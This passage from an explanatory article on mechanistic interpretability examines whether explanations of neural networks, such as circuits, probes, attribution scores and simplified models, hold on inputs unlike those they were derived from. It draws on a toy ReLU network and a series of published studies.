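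They also tested whether circuits with higher scores are more useful. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 small strongly favoured the stereotypical gender, they used a sparse autoencoder to find gender-related features in the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the ten circuits, then switched those features off. The average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" was initially 0.54. It shrank by 0.063 with the highest-scoring circuits and by 0.011 with the lowest-scoring ones. The score therefore helped identify the more useful circuits, but even the features found using the highest-scoring circuits accounted for only a small part of the bias.

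## Why does explaining past decisions not settle what happens on new inputs?

An explanation can be right about every decision a network has made so far and still give the wrong answer for the next input. In the toy network, only h1 and h2 fired on the four inputs in the original table. From the activations and outputs in that table, an analyst would arrive at the account

y = 2·h1 − h2

This reproduces all four outputs. It is also right about causes, because it correctly predicts what happens when any of the three units is set to zero.

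Now suppose the network receives the input (2, 2). Unit h1 is 3 and h2 is 0, so the account predicts an output of 6 and a clear "yes". But the inputs add up to 4, which is enough to activate h3 for the first time, at 1.5. Unit h3 subtracts 15 from the output, so the result is −9 and the answer is "no".

When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, h3 is inactive and the account is exactly right. The analyst could therefore have tested it on a million held-out inputs from this range without discovering the problem.

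### The argument step by step

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An analyst infers an explanation from a finite number of inputs.
2. Different mechanisms can produce the same results on all of those inputs.
3. Mechanisms that agree on those inputs can give different outputs on others.
4. Therefore, the explanation alone does not settle the output on a new input.

Suppose the weight on h3 in the toy network were some other number w instead of −10. On the four inputs in the table, every activation and output would stay the same, and so would the result of every ablation and every patch between those inputs. But at (2, 2) the output would be 6 + 1.5w, which could be any number, depending on w. An analyst could find w by forcing h3 to fire, but would see no reason in the table to try this.

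The wrong prediction came from leaving out h3, and choosing the simplest explanation that fits would repeat that mistake.

The first premise is hardly controversial, though the choice of inputs can matter as much as their number. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. The other two premises need more support, because a network with hand-picked weights shows only that such cases are possible.

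### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The clearest evidence that different mechanisms can fit the same behaviour comes from networks small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

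The researchers ran every possible circuit in the network as if it were a complete network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they then looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the activations of its units. On average, about 536 different sets of gates matched each circuit, which makes 45,543 explanations in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for units that carry it out. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". They tried two candidate algorithms and used activation patching to test whether units matched them. If some units represent a step in the algorithm, patching them should change the output just as changing that step would. Both algorithms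 passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to parts of the network, so even causal experiments didn't single out one mechanism.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number but didn't guarantee a single explanation.

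These counts support the second premise much more than the third. The explanations agree on the XOR inputs, and the study doesn't measure how often they would disagree on other inputs. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that having several explanations may be harmless. Classical mechanics, for example, has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so someone interested only in prediction could use either.

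Lee and colleagues imagine a translation unit that might detect either doctors or men. Which one it detects matters, because the model would use the masculine "el" for a woman who is a doctor if the unit detects doctors, but not if it detects men. The analyst already knows that the unit determines the gender of the output, but can't predict that gender without knowing what will make the unit fire.

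### Different circuits in the same language model

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for a second circuit that is as different as possible from the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2. They found a set of connections that could do the task with all the others switched off, then repeated the search with a penalty for using the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both ranked the correct name higher every time. When the researchers built 20 such circuits, only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

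Two circuits with few connections in common may still compute the same thing, though the evidence is mixed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five language models copy a repeated sequence. They extracted 75 circuits, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits looked specialised for common or rare tokens, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the token groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that the researchers trained to follow two different rules, so the tests are unlikely to have been too weak to find one in the language models.

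Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, came to a different conclusion about GPT-2 small, finding that the explanation often depends on the analyst's choices. Mahale varied seven choices analysts must make, such as the ablation method and the measure of performance, using only options from published work, and got 7,561 usable results. A program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers produce the behaviour and how widely it is spread, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two analysts who picked their settings at random would file different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour is mainly in early layers, and the second most common was that it is mainly in late layers. Part of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but even among circuits of equal size, with size left out of the statement,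 the statements differed 27% of the time. The circuits also behaved differently from one another, with agreement barely above chance.

The two studies are compatible, since Makou and colleagues mainly varied the inputs and Mahale mainly varied the method. Each covers only one or two narrow tasks, but they show that an analyst can't assume two circuits for the same behaviour are interchangeable, and has to compare them on other inputs to find out.

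The result of an intervention can also have more than one explanation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked the small language model Qwen3-0.6B to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected units to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. The ablation alone could not show whether the 12 units held information about capitals or supplied a constant signal that the rest of the model relied on. Giving the units their activations from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because these activations were nearly the same for every question, which suggests that the units supplied a constant signal.

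### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran a similar demonstration with the language model BERT. They gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and passed 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several principal components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations, also predicted this better than chance. The probe was tested on sentences it hadn't been trained on, so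 testing on held-out inputs didn't reveal that the model was untrained. The probe probably worked because random weights scramble a sentence without removing all the differences between words.

The researchers propose comparing any finding with the results of the same analysis on random networks. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

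The test compares the trained network with 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The trained network must beat all 20 to reach the usual 5% threshold. In trained BERT, probes for sentiment did much better than guessing in every layer, but none passed this stricter test. Probes for parts of speech did pass in the middle layers, so the test doesn't reject everything.

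*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced all of a network's weights with random ones. Many saliency methods still produced nearly the same map, and the maps often resembled the output of a program that marks edges in a picture. A map that stays the same when the network changes completely can't be a guide to what that network will do on new inputs.

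These are failures to explain even past decisions, unlike the toy network's failure at (2, 2). Méloux and colleagues nevertheless say that both kinds occur because the available evidence fits more than one explanation. They also call the comparison with random networks a very low bar. The account y = 2·h1 − h2 describes weights that the toy network really has, but still fails on (2, 2).

### An impossibility theorem for attribution scores

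Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that one large class of explanations may provide no information about nearby inputs. They considered someone who knows a feature's attribution score on an input x and wants to know how the output would change if that feature changed. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would help.

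The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the scores φⱼ of all the features add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline:

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is *linear* if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages the effect of adding a feature to many combinations of the others.

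In the toy network, the input (1.2, 1.4) makes h1 1.6, h2 0 and h3 0.1, so the output is 2.2 and the answer is "yes". With (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients give scores of about 1.02 for x1 and 1.18 for x2, so both inputs appear to count in favour of "yes", x2 more strongly. But raising x2 from 1.4 to 1.5 lowers the output to 1.4, and raising it to 1.7 changes the answer to "no". The scores are misleading here because they depend on gradients along the whole line from the baseline to the input, and h3 is 0 on most of that line. The gradient at (1.2, 1.4) itself is −8 for each input, which has the right sign.

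The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around x and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near x with piecewise linear behaviour further away. ReLU networks of a reasonable size are rich enough.

Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any behaviour near x is compatible with any score. The idea is to fix the function near x and bend it elsewhere until the feature has the desired score. A model whose output rises with the feature can therefore have the same score as one whose output falls. Now suppose that a user has some rule for telling these two kinds of model apart from the score alone. In the worst case,

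(chance of recognising a rising model) + (chance of recognising a falling model) ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves a total of 1, so no rule can guarantee to do better than guessing.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so the researchers also tested typical cases. They trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then varied individual features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting the direction of the change and at identifying which features mattered. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

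Under the theorem, gradients are still reliable for small enough changes to the input, and scores can still be informative if the user knows more about the model, such as that it is linear. The proof also doesn't apply to circuits or descriptions of units, which contain more information than one number per feature. The theorem resembles the one by Geirhos and colleagues about feature visualisations because in both cases too many different functions share the same summary.

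### How far an explanation reaches

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general problem in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it by then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two statements imply different colours for emeralds first examined later.

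Goodman argued that people are right to extend terms like "green" because they have a long record of successful use. This is less help with neural networks. In the toy network, the counterpart of "green" is the rule y = 2·h1 − h2, and the counterpart of "grue" is the same rule with 10·(x1 + x2 − 2.5) subtracted whenever the inputs add up to more than 2.5. The network follows the second rule, even though it looks contrived. A ReLU makes the rule change at a threshold, so analysts have less reason to trust the smoother-looking rule in networks built from ReLUs.

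James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) helps describe what the simpler rule achieves. It argues that a generalisation can explain an event without holding everywhere, but must be *invariant*, meaning that it continues to hold under some range of changes, including interventions on the things it describes. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it. This rule explains how far the spring stretches under one kilogram, even though it fails when the weight is heavy enough to deform the spring.

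In the same way, y = 2·h1 − h2 explains why the toy network output "yes" at (1, 1). The formula holds as long as the inputs add up to no more than 2.5, so the mistake is applying it to (2, 2). Knowing why a network made a decision is different from knowing which other inputs the explanation covers, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines an explanation as faithful over a particular data distribution to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. The account of the toy network is perfectly faithful for inputs between 0 and 1, but this doesn't show that it is faithful for inputs outside that range.

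Researchers can test how far an explanation applies by changing the conditions and checking what stays the same, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends. In a second experiment, Yavuz found 12 units that could shift a language model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Groups of units found this way had similar effects on rewordings of the same question but much weaker effects on other questions, which gives at least a rough idea of how far such a finding extends.

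### Reading the answer from the weights

One objection is that h3 was visible all along. Its bias of −2.5 shows when it fires, and its weight of −10 shows its effect on the output. Anyone who had looked at the weights would have predicted "no" at (2, 2).

Explaining a network's past decisions doesn't settle what it will do on new inputs, but this doesn't show that prediction is impossible. The argument applies only to explanations inferred from those decisions. An analyst who also uses the network's weights has further evidence and is doing more than explaining past decisions.

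A ReLU network follows a single linear formula as long as the same units are active, and switches to another when that set changes. Large networks have too many possible sets to check one by one. The toy network has three units and six possible sets, since h3 is never active without h1. The four inputs in the table cover three of these sets, and a person could work through all six in a few minutes. The original transformer's 24,576 units could in principle form 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ sets for each token, a number with about 7,400 digits. Most of these sets presumably never occur, but nobody can tell which ones do by reading through the weights. Trained networks can also contain units that are inactive on familiar inputs, as Geirhos and colleagues found in ResNet, and there is no easy way to tell which of them, if any, would affect the output on other inputs.

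Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare interpretability researchers to physicists who can see and move every particle in the universe but still have to work out how the weather behaves. Researchers can sometimes prove from a network's weights how it behaves on a whole range of inputs, but this is different from explaining its past decisions.

### Running the network instead

A second objection is that anyone can find the network's output at (2, 2) without an explanation, by running the network and reading off the −9.

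The best available way to find out what a model does on a single known input is to run the model on it. For questions about nearby inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend running the model on many of them instead of relying on attribution scores. But this can require a lot of computation. In one of their examples, a user wants to know whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels where a watermark appears. Even assuming the output can't change faster than the pixels do, a test that detects such sensitivity over 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs. In the worst case, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

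Running a network to see what it does requires having the input. A developer deciding whether to release a chatbot doesn't know what people will type. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, which is far too many to try. And if the network controls something, such as a vehicle or a bank account, letting it act may reveal a harmful action too late to prevent it.

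Finally, a single run gives the answer for one input but doesn't show where the answer changes. The result at (2, 2) doesn't show whether the network would output "yes" or "no" at (1.4, 1.4). With an account that includes h3, we can work out the answer for every input where x2 is at least as large as x1. The answer is "yes" if x1 + x2 is more than 1 but less than 2.875, and "no" otherwise.

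## Do explanations found on familiar inputs hold on unfamiliar ones?

The toy network doesn't show how often explanations of trained networks fail on new inputs. Researchers study this by deriving an explanation from one set of inputs and testing it on another. The results vary widely. A simple classifier trained on a chatbot's activations recognised harmful requests almost perfectly even when they came with new jailbreaks. One circuit lost about 70% of its faithfulness score when the question concerned the eighth item in a list instead of the first.

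### One unit, several descriptions

The language model BERT summarises each sentence as 768 numbers in its last layer. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each number as a unit and looked for the sentences that gave it the highest values in each of four collections of text: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and sentences from novels.

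For unit 221, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia sets described events and began with a date. The top sentences from novels described characters pulling something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Any one of these lists, seen alone, would have supported a confident label for the unit.

To check how common this was, annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a unit's top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-sentence sets, compared with 14% of the random sets, so most of the patterns were real. But each unit averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in activation space produced patterns in 82% of sets, about as often as units did.

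In the toy network, the same unit can fit two different descriptions even though its computation never changes. Suppose that one dataset contains only inputs with x2 = 1 and another only inputs with x1 = 1, and that no input is negative. On the first dataset, h1 = max(0, x1 + 1 − 1) = x1, so h1 looks like a detector for x1. On the second, h1 = x2, so it looks like a detector for x2. Each description is exactly right for the dataset it came from but wrong for the other.

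Something similar probably happened in BERT. The four collections occupy different regions of activation space, and a linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its activations. Nearby sentences in each region tend to have similar topics. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to share a topic, whether or not that direction represents a concept in the model.

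Some patterns held in all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, 23–30% of unit-word pairs passed this test. Only 1.9% passed in all four, but that is still far more than chance, since a random ordering would pass in one collection only once in 60 tries. The words were mostly very common ones, such as "can" and "is". The units did carry some information that applied to all the texts, but listing a unit's top ten sentences was a poor way to find it.

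*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that this problem may not affect units that reliably raise the probability of one particular next token. Such a unit should have the same effect in any kind of text, and the top examples for the units in that study came from at least two text sources. This is weak evidence because two sources are not many, and the researchers acknowledge that a unit could still respond most strongly in one kind of context.

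### Dictionary features and simple probes

If the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are the concepts a model uses, they should carry over to new data better than a label based on one text collection. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks on the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained probes to predict the answer from the model's activations at the last token of a text. Linear probes used all the activations, while sparse probes used only the dictionary features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

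For eight of the tasks, the test data differed from the training data. The researchers translated some texts into another language, altered the way names were written, or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. For two tasks, they used existing harder versions. The linear probes did better overall, although the researchers had expected the dictionary to help under these conditions.

For example, one feature had the automated description "mentions of living rooms". It identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but on French translations its AUROC was 0.64, not far above the 0.5 of guessing. Kantamneni and colleagues then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature fired more strongly on the English than on any of the others, and not at all on the French. The description was accurate for English, but the feature detected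 something closer to an English phrase than to the concept of a living room.

The researchers also checked whether the sparse probes relied on irrelevant features. They had another language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the least relevant. On two of three tasks, this raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. All eight features seemed necessary for the third task. Most of the loss therefore came from relevant features that didn't work on the new data.

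Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 for a task closer to practical safety work. The task was to detect requests with harmful intent, including those disguised by a jailbreak. The training data combined harmful and harmless requests with four jailbreaks. It also included innocent prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. The 3,850 prompts in the new test set came from other sources and used two other jailbreaks and other innocent rewordings.

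A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. A probe limited to a single dictionary feature couldn't fit the training data. A sparse probe with about 20 features was nearly perfect on held-out prompts of the familiar kind but clearly worse on the new set. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed about half the gap between the sparse and linear probes, consistent with Kissane and colleagues' earlier work on refusal. A dictionary's contents therefore depend partly on the text used to train it.

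Another measurement helps explain the gap. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the original dictionary's reconstructions of the activations instead of on the activations themselves. This lowered the AUROC by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on the new prompts, about 27 times as much. The information that the dictionary discarded therefore mattered mainly on the new prompts.

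The linear probe's success came partly from careful preparation of the data. In an early version, only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have learned to look for question marks. The researchers noticed this because a dictionary feature for question marks separated the two groups well, and they removed the difference before training the final probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where the AI's texts more often ended in a full stop. They could also find it with an ordinary linear probe, by looking at the text that the probe scored highest.

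Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, doubts that the DeepMind results show much about dictionaries. He argues that the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, so even a perfect dictionary might not give sparse probes an advantage. He thinks a fairer test would have people choose or exclude features based on what the features mean. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so a large gap on that task still counts against dictionaries.

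Marks also points out that a linear probe used only as a classifier isn't an interpretation. It detects harmful requests without explaining how the model handles them. Its labels describe the request, which Smith and colleagues counted as harmful whether or not the model refused it. A score of 0.999 shows that this information is available in the activations under new jailbreaks, but not that the model will act on it.

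### Circuits on other versions of a task

Circuits make a more direct claim about behaviour, since researchers score them by how well they reproduce the model's output. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on others. They used GPT-2 small and two larger models, and wrote 32 variants of four tasks:

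- naming the indirect object, as in the sentences about Mary and John
- entity binding, such as completing "Box D contains the" after a list of which object is in which box
- addition
- completing a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text.

The variants changed the wording, the difficulty or the subject matter, but not the task. For each variant, the researchers used 600 prompts to find a circuit, keeping the top 5% of the model's connections. They then took pairs of variants and tested each one's circuit on the other's test prompts. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse on those prompts than the other variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

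| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. Some of the failures may be small, since any drop beyond the noise counts as a failure, but others were severe. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. The circuits for these two positions were also the least alike, and transfer weakened steadily as the positions moved further apart.

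When a circuit found on one variant of a task also works on another, but not the reverse, the mechanism for the first variant may include the mechanism for the second. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit found mainly on sums of three numbers also covered sums of two, but a circuit for two numbers didn't cover three. An analyst who studies only the easier variant would miss part of what the model does on the harder one.

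Sequence completion transferred in every case. Makou and colleagues studied essentially the same task, so their conclusion that many circuits share one mechanism may hold for copying but not for entity binding.

A circuit's high score on a mixed dataset doesn't rule out separate mechanisms for the tasks in it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and a circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. When Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of the two tasks, they found one that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding by combining connections from both separate circuits. Someone who saw only the combined circuit's scores could easily conclude that the model handles both tasks in the same way.

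Rai and colleagues suggest clustering examples for which the same connections seem to matter, then finding a circuit for each cluster. For all seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, their program put most examples of the two variants into different clusters. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently easier to tell apart than circuits from randomly chosen groups. The researchers also leave open how to assign a new example to a cluster, which an analyst would need to do before using the circuits for prediction.

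### Circuits with a stability guarantee

*Certified Circuits* takes another approach, which is to keep only the parts of a circuit that don't depend on a few particular examples. The method works with any program that finds circuits:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random, with probability p, and find a circuit from the examples that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each part of the network appears in the circuit.
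3. Include a part if there is strong statistical evidence that it appears with a probability above a threshold τ, and rule it out if there is equally strong evidence that it is absent with a probability above τ. Leave all other parts undecided, and out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers *edits* to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. It follows from the random deletions. With r edits, the chance that a run deletes every changed example is pʳ, and in those runs the edits make no difference. The edits can therefore change a part's probability of appearing by at most 1 − pʳ. If that probability was above τ, it stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5. Solving for r gives the largest number of edits the guarantee covers:

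r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. For images, the researchers used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. One edit can lower the probability by at most 0.4, from 0.95 to 0.55, so the part still has a majority. Two edits could lower it by 0.64, enough to lose the majority, so r = 1. In one language task r was as high as 59, but only because the program deleted each of the 100 prompts with probability 0.99, leaving an average of one prompt per run.

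The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, but it covers only whether a part belongs in the circuit, not whether the circuit will match the model on new inputs. Replacing a handful of examples is also a much smaller change than moving to a different kind of data, so evidence about new data has to come from experiments.

In those experiments, the researchers found circuits for 100 classes of ordinary photographs in the image classifier ResNet-101 and tested them on unusual ones. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs selected because they fool classifiers, certified circuits labelled 94% of images correctly, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full network.

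The certified circuit is a more accurate classifier than the network, but it predicts the network's behaviour very poorly, because it recognises nearly all of these images and the network gets nearly all of them wrong. However, the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100% on crocodiles. They also reported each type of circuit at whichever size scored best on the test set.

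In the language tests, the circuits' accuracy was closer to the model's. On a harder version of the indirect-object task, with distracting clauses added, GPT-2 small was right 79% of the time, ordinary circuits 85% and certified circuits 91%. Here too, the certified circuits were the most accurate, but their accuracy was also the furthest from that of the model they were supposed to explain.

### Simplified versions of a network

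Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for example by keeping only the directions in which they vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) checked whether a network still behaves the same way after such a simplification. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The task was to predict the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

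This task is useful because the researchers could control how new inputs differed from the training data. Some had familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets but different bracket types, some had new arrangements, and some had deeper nesting than any in training. The original transformers were nearly perfect on new arrangements and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the queries and keys in the second layer, which determine which positions the attention head attends to. They either reduced them to a few dimensions or replaced each one with the nearest of a small number of typical values. They derived both simplifications from 1,000 training sequences. When the queries and keys were reduced to only four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements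 the two often differed, usually because the original was right and the simplified model was wrong, so an analyst relying on the simplified model would have underestimated the original.

This seems to be because the main directions captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth. That was enough for familiar sequences, but the original model also used finer distinctions that accounted for little of the variation in the training data. A dictionary built from the toy network's original four inputs leaves out h3 for a similar reason.

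A third simplification, which didn't depend on any data, made the attention head attend only to the position with the highest score instead of spreading its attention across positions. This version matched the original on both familiar and new arrangements. On deeper nesting it was slightly more accurate than the original, so an analyst relying on it would have overestimated the transformer's accuracy.

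The researchers repeated the experiment with four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character in Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The drop was largest where the model had to copy a name from earlier in the code or close a bracket, and smallest for spaces and standard keywords. Simplifying one attention head that copies earlier names reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages.

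These are small models, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit at once could produce larger errors.

### Why some explanations carried over

Accuracy on familiar inputs didn't show which explanations would hold on unfamiliar ones. The feature for living rooms, the circuit for the first object in a list and the four-dimensional bracket model all did very well on the data they came from.

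The range of the data used to find an explanation seems to matter more. The training data for the linear probe for harmful intent included several jailbreaks and innocent prompts that looked harmful, so simple cues were less likely to work. The circuit for three-number sums also covered the easier case. Each of Unit 221's labels came from one kind of text and applied only to that kind. But varied data isn't enough, because DeepMind's sparse probes learned from the same prompts as the linear probe and did worse on new ones.

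The methods differed in how much information they discarded. Sparse autoencoders and dimension reduction both discard whatever contributes least on familiar data, and some of what each discarded turned out to matter on new data. Friedman and colleagues suggest that including unfamiliar inputs when deriving a simplification might help, but they warn that a feature can be important for new inputs and still vary too little to be kept.

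An explanation is also more likely to hold if the network handles the new inputs in the same way as the old ones. Copying a sequence apparently uses much the same mechanism in every variant Rai and colleagues tried, but retrieving the first object in a list uses a different mechanism from retrieving the eighth. The wording of the two retrieval questions does not reveal this difference, and the researchers discovered it only by testing the circuits on both.

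## Can measurements inside a network forecast its behaviour on unseen inputs?

Forecasting goes a step further than the transfer experiments because researchers must use measurements inside a network to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs before checking the outputs. Lee and colleagues consider this the strongest way to evaluate an interpretation, but think current methods are poorly equipped for it. Of four common families of methods, they rated sparse autoencoders and probes as possibly predictive. They rated concept bottleneck models and attention patterns as not predictive, although one of the clearest forecasts so far came from attention patterns.

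### Two rules that agree on all the training data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets "true" or "false". They chose the strings so that two different rules would fit all of them. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The rules are:

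- *Counting rule*: the string is true if o(n) = c(n).
- *Nesting rule*: the string is true if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

The extra condition means that a bracket can't close before one has opened.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | true | true | training data |
| `())))(` | false | false | training data |
| `())(()` | true | false | new test strings only |

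The training data contained 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets. The models had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer. They also differed in their random starting weights, the order of the training data, and the strength of *weight decay*, a training penalty that keeps weights small. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the kinds seen in training, so this accuracy couldn't be used to tell which rule a model had learned.

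The researchers then gave each model 1,000 strings of the third kind. A model that follows the counting rule labels all of these "true", and one that follows the nesting rule labels them all "false". Sixty-six models labelled every string "true", 28 labelled at least 90% of them "false", and the rest fell in between.

Eighteen of the one-layer models instead labelled a new string "true" if its first symbol was an opening bracket. They can't have used this shortcut on the familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, it resembles h3 in the toy network.

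### Predicting the rule from attention heads

To forecast which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues examined where its heads attended at the end of each familiar string, where the model gives its answer. They call a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. In `())(()`, only the third bracket is a violation. A head tracks violations in a string if it gives every violation more attention than any other position, or gives every violation less. A *hierarchical head* does this in at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions. Among the familiar strings, only false ones can contain both, since a properly nested string has no violations.

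Unlike the counting rule, the nesting rule depends on where violations occur, so the researchers expected models with hierarchical heads to follow it on new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with at least one hierarchical head labelled most of the new strings "false", as the nesting rule requires. But only 68% of the models that behaved this way had such a head. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer can check nesting with uniform attention, so the absence of a hierarchical head is weaker evidence than its presence.

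The 96% is also less impressive than it looks, because two-layer models tended towards the nesting rule anyway. AUROC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, is a fairer measure here, as it doesn't depend on how common each rule is. Li and colleagues compared three predictors on models that they had kept out of the analysis:

| Predictor | AUROC, familiar training settings | AUROC, new training settings |
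|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If other models trained with the same number of layers, number of heads and weight decay are available, these training settings predict the rule better than anything measured inside the model. But when the researchers held out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, the settings did little better than guessing, while the heads still gave some information about the rule. Internal measurements are therefore most useful for a model trained differently from those already studied.

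The attention statistics are 15 summary numbers, such as the largest attention weight, calculated without reference to violations. They did slightly better than the hierarchical heads, so the forecast didn't require the concept of a violation. However, a person can understand a forecast based on violations much more easily than one based on 15 averages and extremes.

### Heads that work against the rule they predict

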